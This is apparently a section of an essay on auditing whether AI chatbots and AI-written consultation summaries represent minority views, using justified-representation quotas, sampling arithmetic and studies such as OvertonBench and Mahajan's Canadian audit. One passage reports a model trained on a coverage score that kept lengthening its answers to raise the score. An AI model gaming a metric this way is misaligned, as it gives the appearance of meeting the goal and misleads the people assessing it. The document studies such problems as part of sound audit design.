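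Lawmakers have narrowed the definition with lists and measurable tests, and both leave people out. Section 203 does not cover Arabic speakers because they are not on the list. Demos' *Language Access & Local Voting Rights* (2026) describes how the Michigan cities of Dearborn and Hamtramck adopted their own policies in 2022 to fill the gap. Korean speakers in Los Angeles were on the list and numbered more than 10,000, but did not meet the law's education test because their literacy rate was above the national average. The city printed materials in Korean anyway, which an election official called "sound public policy" in the Los Angeles Times (1993).

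Under a 1955 German declaration, anyone may profess to belong to the Danish minority, and officials may not check. This works partly because people gain little by claiming falsely, as the SSW, the minority's party, still has to win its votes. But a chatbot developer who gave double weight to anyone who claimed to be vulnerable would invite organised campaigns to make the claim.

People on opposite sides of a dispute may also both see themselves as victims. A conservative congregation and a gay couple may each feel that the other's supporters are driving them out of public life, and both may have evidence. A developer can ask whether something keeps a group's views from reaching this particular system, without deciding who has suffered more. It can check, for example, whether few raters belong to the group, whether its members can use the product in their own language, and whether they risk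 punishment for speaking openly. A majority that feels persecuted would seldom qualify for a lower threshold, and neither would a wealthy minority with its own newspapers.

The developer should not be the only judge of which groups qualify for a lower threshold, since it also bears the cost of any accommodation. It could publish its criteria, let groups appeal to someone outside the company, and set an end date for the lower threshold. Section 203 of the Voting Rights Act (*Sec. 10503* in the U.S. Code) applies only until August 2032, and the Census Bureau checks every five years which areas it covers.

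Some groups may not want special treatment. Kymlicka cites Orest Kruhlak, who knew of no reputable ethnic organisation that had asked for reserved seats in Canada's parliament, and warns that the added visibility carries risks. Another long-standing worry is that special provision keeps people apart. Opponents of the 1992 law argued that translated ballots would weaken the incentive to learn English, while Senator Edward Kennedy replied that they brought people into the country's political life. Kennedy's reply is more convincing as a defence of guaranteeing that a group is heard than of handing its affairs to a separate body.

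### Disagreement within a vulnerable group

A vulnerable group is different from a dissenting group because a disability or a language does not determine anyone's opinion. In the population of 1,000, 60 vulnerable people might be spread across all five groups. Even people with the same background often disagree. Ali and colleagues measured how much raters within a group agreed about toxicity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.44 among Black raters, 0.35 among White raters, 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men.

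Extra weight should therefore go to each person, not to the group as a block. Suppose that 45 of the 60 support their association's position and 15 reject it. With double weight, the 45 count as 90, which is below the Droop quota of 117.8, so the association's statement does not qualify for inclusion. A developer who assumed that all 60 agreed would count 120 and include it. The 15 dissenters can also use their double weight to support another statement. If all 60 approve a sentence asking officials to consult them before changing a service, that sentence qualifies with a weighted total of 120.

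Outsiders can also mistake the views of a group's relatives or carers for the group's own. Wang and colleagues note that relatives and carers of autistic people may press for medical treatment, while autistic people's own preference for accommodation and less stigma has been neglected. A developer who consulted only a parents' organisation could find wide agreement and still misrepresent autistic people.

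The Justice Department's *Language Minority Citizens* tells election officials that minority leaders are an important starting point, but that they should go on to consult teachers, churches, unions, businesses and pensioners' groups, and keep a record of whom they consulted. An AI developer could also consult former members and group members who belong to none of its organisations. If these people disagree with the leaders about something that matters to the answer, the answer should report the disagreement, even if that leaves less room for the leaders' view.

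## Auditing whether a threshold is met

Suppose a developer promises that its chatbot will mention every view that at least 5% of people hold. To check the promise, an auditor needs four things:

- A stated threshold, including what a group that reaches it will get, such as a mention, a fair statement of its reasons or a share of the space.
- A reference population, so that everyone knows whom the 5% is a share of.
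- A way to find the groups, because people don't arrive sorted by opinion.
- A test that shows whether the output reflects each group.

Without the first two, an auditor can easily produce measurements but will struggle to interpret them. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), a paper on demographic targets for AI outputs, makes this point about entropy, a measure of how evenly outputs are spread over categories. If a chatbot gives the five views in the population of 1,000 in proportion to their support, the entropy is about 1.76 bits. If it gives each view equally often, the entropy reaches its maximum of 2.32 bits. An auditor who rewarded high entropy would push the developer to present the view held by 30 people as often as the view held by 520, although nobody had decided that it should appear that often.

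An audit also has to test for the kind of representation that was promised. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared AI-written book reviews with readers' reviews. Some models covered nearly the full range of perspectives but underrepresented the rarer ones. These models would do well on a test of whether a view ever appears and badly on a test of proportions. The study's software for finding recurring themes also excluded sentences that fitted none of them, so the most unusual opinions were left out of the comparison.

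An auditor also needs to see the sources behind an answer, because the answer alone doesn't show whether it reflects the views in them. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on the discussion site Reddit, distinguishes between an answer that is plausible and one that faithfully presents the range of views in its sources.

### How many people to ask

If a share p of the population belongs to a group, the chance that a random sample of n people contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, an auditor needs

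n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Group's share | Sample needed to find one member |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One member is hardly enough to learn what a group thinks. To have a 95% chance of including at least ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, an audit needs a random sample of nearly 1,600 people.

Estimating a group's size is harder than finding it. If 5% of a random sample of 1,000 people hold a view, the margin of error is

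1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0135,

or 1.35 percentage points. The true share could easily be anywhere from 3.65% to 6.35%, so the auditor can't tell whether the group reaches a 5% threshold. An audit based on a sample therefore needs a third verdict, "too close to call", besides pass and fail.

A survey can miss a small group entirely. If none of the 1,000 people surveyed holds a view, up to 0.3% of the population may still hold it, which is 30,000 people in a country with ten million adults. By the same arithmetic, if a chatbot answers the same question 299 times without giving a view, the auditor can be 95% confident that it gives that view less than 1% of the time.

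All these figures assume a random sample. People who answer a public consultation choose to do so, and collecting more answers doesn't make the respondents more typical of the public.

### The JR value

To check a single output for justified representation (JR), an auditor can calculate its JR value, which is the size of the largest unrepresented cohesive group divided by the Hare quota. The output satisfies JR if the value is below 1.

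In the population of 1,000, an eight-place output with statements from only the groups of 520 and 270 has a JR value of 120/125 = 0.96. Adding a statement from the group of 120 lowers the value to 60/125 = 0.48, and also adding one from the group of 60 lowers it to 30/125 = 0.24. Dividing the JR value by the number of places gives the largest left-out group as a share of the population, which is 0.24/8 = 3% in the last case.

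An auditor can also use the JR value to check the Droop quota. The output passes if the value is at most k/(k + 1), or about 0.89 for eight places. An output with a value of 0.96 therefore fails under the Droop quota, even though it passes under the Hare quota.

Calculating whether a threshold is met is simple when people either approve a statement or don't. In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) published the first algorithms for ratings on a scale. They wanted to audit deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss a policy in small groups and then question a panel of experts. The panel only has time for a few of the questions participants propose.

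In an invented example, six people rate questions from 0 to 10, and there is time for three questions, so the Hare quota is two people. The table shows each person's ratings of their favourite among the three chosen questions and of one question the moderator left out.

| Person | Favourite chosen question | Omitted question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
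| 6 | 2 | 5 |

The simpler of the two algorithms works like this:

1. Take a rating from the middle column, such as 4.
2. Count the people who rate the omitted question above 4 and every chosen question at 4 or below. These are persons 4, 5 and 6, so the count is three.
3. Do the same for the other ratings in the middle column. The counts for 9, 8, 6, 3 and 2 are zero, zero, two, two and one.
4. Repeat this for every other omitted question, and keep the largest count.

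If no other question gives a count above three, the JR value is 3/2 = 1.5, and the selection fails.

Four people prefer the omitted question to all the chosen ones, but the algorithm counts only three. Person 3 rates a chosen question 6 and person 6 rates the omitted question only 5, so no single level of satisfaction is above what all four have and below what the omitted question would give them.

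This method takes about m × n² steps for m questions and n people. The faster algorithm sorts the ratings, then lowers the level once from top to bottom. People join the count when the level falls to their rating of the omitted question and leave permanently when it falls to their rating of a chosen question. The number of steps grows as m × n × log n, so the algorithm is fast enough for a moderator to use during an event.

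### Questions for experts in 12 sessions

De and colleagues applied the audit to 12 past sessions. Eight came from a 2023 event on reforming American democracy, and four came from Meta-sponsored events on AI in 2023 and 2024. Participants had not rated one another's questions, so the researchers used software to estimate the ratings. They turned each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and assumed that whoever proposed a question would like others with similar embeddings. The audit counted each proposed question as one voter, so people who had proposed nothing were given no weight.

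The researchers compared the moderators' choices with random selections, with the selection that minimised the JR value, and with new questions that GPT-4o wrote to summarise the proposals. The averages below cover the 12 sessions.

| Who or what chose the questions | Average JR value | Range | Sessions above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator | 1.10 | 0.74 to 2.23 | 6 |
| Random choice | 1.25 | 1.08 to 1.46 | 12 |
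| Optimising software | 0.37 | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, average of 100 attempts | 0.82 | 0.55 to 1.05 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 attempts | 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.58 | 0 |

Moderators' selections failed justified representation (JR) in half of the sessions, and in three they did worse than the average random choice. In the worst case, there was time for 11 of 293 questions. The quota was about 27, but the largest group with a shared complaint numbered about 60.

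The model's average selection beat the moderator's in ten sessions. Its best attempt beat the optimising software in three sessions, tied in three and lost in six. The model can beat the software because it can write a question that combines several people's concerns, while the software must use the questions as proposed. Since an audit takes little time, a moderator can have a model draft 100 sets of questions and keep the one with the lowest JR value.

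The comparison somewhat favours the software, because it minimised the same score that De and colleagues used to judge it. But its selections still had low JR values when they recalculated those values with other embeddings. Moderators may also have had good reasons for their choices that a similarity score doesn't measure, such as whether the experts could answer a question.

### Canada's AI consultation

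For its 2025–2026 AI strategy, the Canadian government asked the public 26 questions and received more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. A government department used language models to sort the responses, with human review at several stages, and published summaries. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, checked two of the summaries, each six sentences long, against the responses. One covered education and skills (2,496 usable responses) and the other covered safety and public trust (2,757).

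Mahajan scored each respondent by how similar the embedding of their text was to that of the closest sentence in the summary. Anyone who scored more than one standard deviation below the average counted as excluded. By this measure, the summaries excluded 421 people on education (16.9%) and 422 on trust (15.3%).

These percentages are less informative than they look because, in any bell-shaped set of scores, about 16% fall more than one standard deviation below the average. Even an excellent summary could therefore "exclude" that many people. When Mahajan moved the cutoff to half a standard deviation, the figures rose to 31.8% and 26.4%.

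Knowing which groups scored low is more useful, because the groups ranked in the same order at every cutoff. Software had sorted the responses into nine topic clusters for education and seven for trust. The table shows some of these clusters.

| Summary | Cluster | People | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of classroom technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
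| Education | Holistic education and community | 304 | 34.5% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0% |

On education, critics of classroom technology and opponents of AI make up about 69% of the people excluded. On trust, people who distrusted oversight or rejected AI make up about 65%. Mahajan calls the pattern unambiguous, but the summary covered almost all of the 304 sceptics about AI in education, and half of the people who wanted transparency and regulation counted as excluded.

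Scores also varied with how people wrote. The average score was just over 0.5. The shortest fifth of responses scored about 0.04 lower than comparable longer ones, while responses in assertive language scored about 0.02 higher. Among the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, those excluded on one had 6.65 times the odds of being excluded on the other.

Mahajan also replaced each official summary with six randomly chosen responses. The official summaries' average scores were 9.1% lower than those of the random sets for education and 8.0% lower for trust. Part of this gap may come from style, since members of the public probably write more like one another than like a government department.

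#### Comparing the clusters with quotas

Mahajan did not compare the clusters with a quota, but we can calculate quotas by treating the six sentences of a summary as six places. For education, the Hare quota is 2,496/6 = 416 and the Droop quota is 2,496/7 ≈ 356.6. For trust, they are 459.5 and about 393.9.

| Critics | People | Hare | Droop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of AI in society | 387 | Below | Above |
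| Critics of classroom technology | 173 | Below | Below |
| Both of these education clusters | 560 | Above | Above |
| People who reject AI | 321 | Below | Below |
| People who distrust oversight | 193 | Below | Below |
| Both of these trust clusters | 514 | Above | Above |

The opponents of AI in society qualify for a sentence under the Droop quota but not under the Hare quota. The critics of classroom technology meet neither quota by themselves, but the two clusters together meet both.

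However, these are clusters of similar texts, and nobody has shown that they are cohesive groups. A parent who objects to companies collecting pupils' data and a person who wants AI banned might both approve of a sentence calling for caution, or they might agree on nothing. To find out, someone would have to write the sentence and ask both people whether they approve of it.

JR also counts only people whom the output doesn't already represent. By Mahajan's measure, the education summary excluded about 136 of the 173 critics of classroom technology and 156 of the 387 opponents of AI. That makes about 292 people, fewer than either quota, so these figures would not show that the summary violates JR even if all 560 critics and opponents agreed on a statement.

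### Testing chatbots' answers with people

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked people directly whether AI answers reflected their views. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, uses 60 questions, 15 of them political and the rest about subjects such as family, religion and work. The 1,209 participants, a sample that matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party, each took three questions. For each one, they

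1. wrote down their own view,
2. rated how well the answers of eight models represented it, from 1 to 5, and
3. voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

Software then grouped people who had voted alike. These groups are closer to being cohesive than Canada's topic clusters. On average, members approved 85% of the statements by others in their group and 49% of the statements by people outside it.

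A model's answer covers a group if its members' average rating is at least 4. The model's score is the share of groups it covers, averaged over the questions. The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, so on average their answers left out the viewpoints of more than half the groups. Counting a group as covered when any of the eight answers covered it would raise the score to only 0.69.

Newer models have not closed the gap. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored 0.44 on an adjusted version of the benchmark when asked to include several perspectives. An AI judge replaced the human raters, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

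#### One person as a viewpoint

Each question had about 60 respondents (1,209 × 3 / 60), so one person was about 1.7% of the sample. For each question, Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried minimum group sizes of one, three and five people and used the settings that separated the groups most clearly. The smallest share that could count as a viewpoint therefore varied from about 1.7% to about 8% depending on the question, and it wasn't based on a judgment about which groups deserved representation.

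The main score gives every group equal weight. On the death penalty, DeepSeek R1's answer covered four of nine viewpoints, for a score of 0.44, but those four contained only 6.6% of the respondents, which works out to four people, one per viewpoint. On gay conversion, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer covered two of 13 viewpoints, but those two contained 82% of the respondents.

To deal with this, the researchers also report a score that weights each group by its size. Adjusted for question difficulty, the models' average scores were 0.48 weighted and 0.39 unweighted. An auditor needs both scores because the weighted one hardly changes if an answer leaves out a small group, while the unweighted one can count a single unusual respondent as much as the majority.

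#### How well an AI judge replaces people

Repeating such a survey for every new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings on the political questions. They gave it a participant's written view and ratings of seven answers, and it predicted the participant's rating of the eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the participant's seven other ratings was nearly as accurate, with an error of 0.70.

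The researchers also report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' human scores and the scores based on predictions, where 1 would mean the same order. They replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time and kept those of the other seven, so even putting the replaced model in a random position would give an average correlation of about 0.84. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking.

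The human scores were close together, so small errors could easily change the models' ranking. The largest error was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people scored at 0.23 and the judge at 0.33. The judge may be good enough for discarding weak versions of a model during development, one use that Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, but it is not accurate enough for certifying that a model meets a threshold.

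### Finding out who had too much influence

A JR value shows how large a neglected group is, but not who gained at its expense. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters, 2026) uses imaginary payments to show who did. As in the payment certificate for the core, people pay only for included statements they approve and can keep any money they don't spend. Here, however, budgets can differ from person to person, every included statement has the same price, and the supporters of an omitted statement can together have at most that price left over.

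A person's budget, meaning what they spend plus what they keep, measures their influence on the output. If equal budgets can explain the output, people had roughly equal influence.

Suppose an eight-place output for the population of 1,000 consists of eight statements from the group of 520. Suppose also that each statement costs 1,000 units and that each of the other groups has a statement of its own that the output omits.

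| Group | Total spent | Most it can have left over | Largest budget per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 8,000 | n/a | 15.4 |
| 270 | 0 | 1,000 | 3.7 |
| 120 | 0 | 1,000 | 8.3 |
| 60 | 0 | 1,000 | 16.7 |
| 30 | 0 | 1,000 | 33.3 |

The 520 have no reason to keep anything in this example, so their budget equals what they spent. Each member of the 520 had more than four times as much influence as a member of the 270, and nearly twice as much as a member of the 120. Even with 15.4 units each, like the majority, the 60 and the 30 would not have had enough for a statement. The payments therefore show unfairness to the 270 and the 120 but not to the two smallest groups.

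Many sets of payments can explain the same output, so an auditor needs a rule for choosing among them. Boehmer and colleagues tested three rules on 1,000 simulated votes in which some voters secretly had more weight than others. Their main rule, which lets voters earn and spend money gradually, recovered the hidden weights with a correlation above 0.7 in 65% of cases. A simpler rule, which splits each statement's cost equally among its supporters, did so in 73%, and a rule that makes budgets as equal as possible did so in 37%. An auditor could use such results to decide which groups to investigate, but they are too unreliable to prove that a particular person had too little influence.

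### When similar words stand in for approval

The audits of deliberative polls and of Canada's consultation both assume that people approve of texts that resemble their own. De and colleagues tested their embeddings on pairs of Quora questions that people had labelled as having the same or different meanings. When one pair of each kind was compared, the embeddings rated the same-meaning pair as more similar about 87% of the time. But judging whether two questions mean the same thing is easier than judging whether someone would be satisfied with a question they didn't write.

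Two texts about the same subject can also score as similar when they express opposite views. The Canadians who were sceptical of AI in education may have scored well because they wrote about the same things as the summary, whether or not it conveyed their scepticism. A score can also be too low, as in Mahajan's example of a summary that turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement". The respondent would score only moderately, although the summary has not left them out. The official summary on trust included a sentence about strong scepticism and strict regulation, but 88.1% of the people who distrusted oversight still counted as excluded.

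The choice of embedding model affects results for individuals more than for groups. When Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other models, the same clusters scored poorly, and the models agreed with the original on 86% to 91% of respondents. Those figures overstate how well the models agree on who is excluded, because most people are not excluded under any model. If two models each exclude 16% of people and agree on 86% of all respondents, only about 56% of the people one model excludes are also excluded by the other. Mahajan therefore treats a low score as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

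Developers can also exploit similarity scores. Fu and colleagues found that their software often matched several sentences of an answer to the same human view, partly because they all repeated words from the question. The researchers masked those words and let each view match only one sentence. When they rewarded a model for coverage but not for avoiding repetition, its answers kept getting longer. An auditor should therefore fix the length of the outputs and ask some of the people concerned whether the software's scores are right.

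### Splitting and merging groups

Whoever draws the boundaries between groups can decide which of them meet the threshold. For the Canadian responses on trust, Mahajan's procedure first recommended 15 clusters. These changed too much when the software sorted random subsets of the responses, so Mahajan cut the number to seven. That was a good statistical reason, but the change also raised the average cluster size from 184 people to 394. The Droop quota was 393.9, so few of the 15 clusters would have been likely to meet it.

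A developer who wanted to leave out the group of 120 could report its religious and political halves as two groups of 60. Merging groups can also hurt one of them. If the developer combines the 30 with the 270 and finds that the output covers the combined group on average, the audit won't show whether it covers the 30. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) argues that no choice here is neutral. Averaging a group's disagreements, weighting them or dividing the group each produces a different account of who its members are, and each can favour some members' views over others'.

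The JR check is harder to manipulate in this way because it counts whoever approves each statement, without first sorting people into groups. But its result depends on which statements are available. De and colleagues could test only the questions that participants had proposed, so they could not rule out that a large group would have preferred a question nobody had proposed. An auditor can reduce this problem by letting outsiders submit statements. If enough unrepresented people approve one of them to fill a quota, the output fails the check.

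### Coordinated campaigns

If a consultation is open to anyone and its summary has eight places, the group of 60 could pass the Droop quota by adding 58 invented people, because its 118 members would then be more than a ninth of the 1,058 participants (about 117.6). The group of 30 would need to add 92.

Mahajan treated nearly identical responses as coordinated spam and kept one from each set, which removed only two responses per topic. This rule would count 60 members of a congregation who sign the same letter as one person, even though 60 people hold that view. It would also count one person as 60 if they used a language model to write the same letter in 60 different ways.

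Verifying people is therefore better than verifying texts. An organiser can give each invited person a single-use code and report form letters separately, with the number of people who signed them. An auditor can also compare the consultation with a random survey. If 12% of submissions but only 2% of respondents to a large survey support a view, the consultation is a poor guide to how common the view is, though the arguments in it may still deserve an answer.

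### The privacy of tiny groups

An audit that reports results for very small groups can expose their members. If a town publishes that both local members of a sect oppose a new school policy, their neighbours will know what each of them thinks. To prevent this, statistical offices often withhold counts below a minimum, such as five or ten.

Withholding one group's size may not hide it, because readers can subtract the other groups from the total. If a table gives a total of 1,000 and groups of 520, 270, 120 and 60, the missing group has 30 members. The auditor could combine the two smallest groups into one of 90, but then nobody could see whether the output had left out the group of 30.

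An independent auditor can instead examine the full data in confidence and publish only whether each small group passed. If even that would identify members, the auditor would need their consent to publish it. Mahajan's software also lets respondents check privately whether a summary reflects what they wrote. Asking the members of a group of two or three is more accurate and more discreet than publishing any statistic about them.

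### What a published audit should contain

Mahajan recommends that governments publish audit results with every AI-assisted consultation report, so that researchers, journalists and campaigners can check them. Suppose the 1,000 people are a random sample of a country's adults, and a developer has promised a statement in an eight-place summary to every view with at least 5% support. The published audit could look like this:

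| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Promise | One statement, with its main reason, for every view with at least 5% support |
| People counted | 1,000 adults, with the response rate and the languages offered |
| Groups | Formed from votes on 40 statements, with results for four, five and six groups |
| Output | Model version, date, full prompt and word limit |
| Test | Ratings by members of each group, and how often any AI judge agreed with them |
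| Groups at or above 5% | 520, 270 and 120, all included |
| Too close to call | 60 (6%, with a margin of 1.5 points), included |
| Largest group left out | 30 people, JR value 0.24 |
| Auditor | Name, who paid, and how to challenge the result |

Mahajan's audit removed 71 French responses on education and 83 on trust, so it can't show how the summaries treated Canadians who wrote in French.

The developer should settle the promise, the method for finding groups and the test before anyone sees the output. Otherwise it could try several methods and publish only the results of one that it passes. The audit report should also include the statement that the largest left-out group wanted, unless doing so would identify the group's members. Readers can then judge whether the statement belonged in the summary, and the next summary can include it if there is room.
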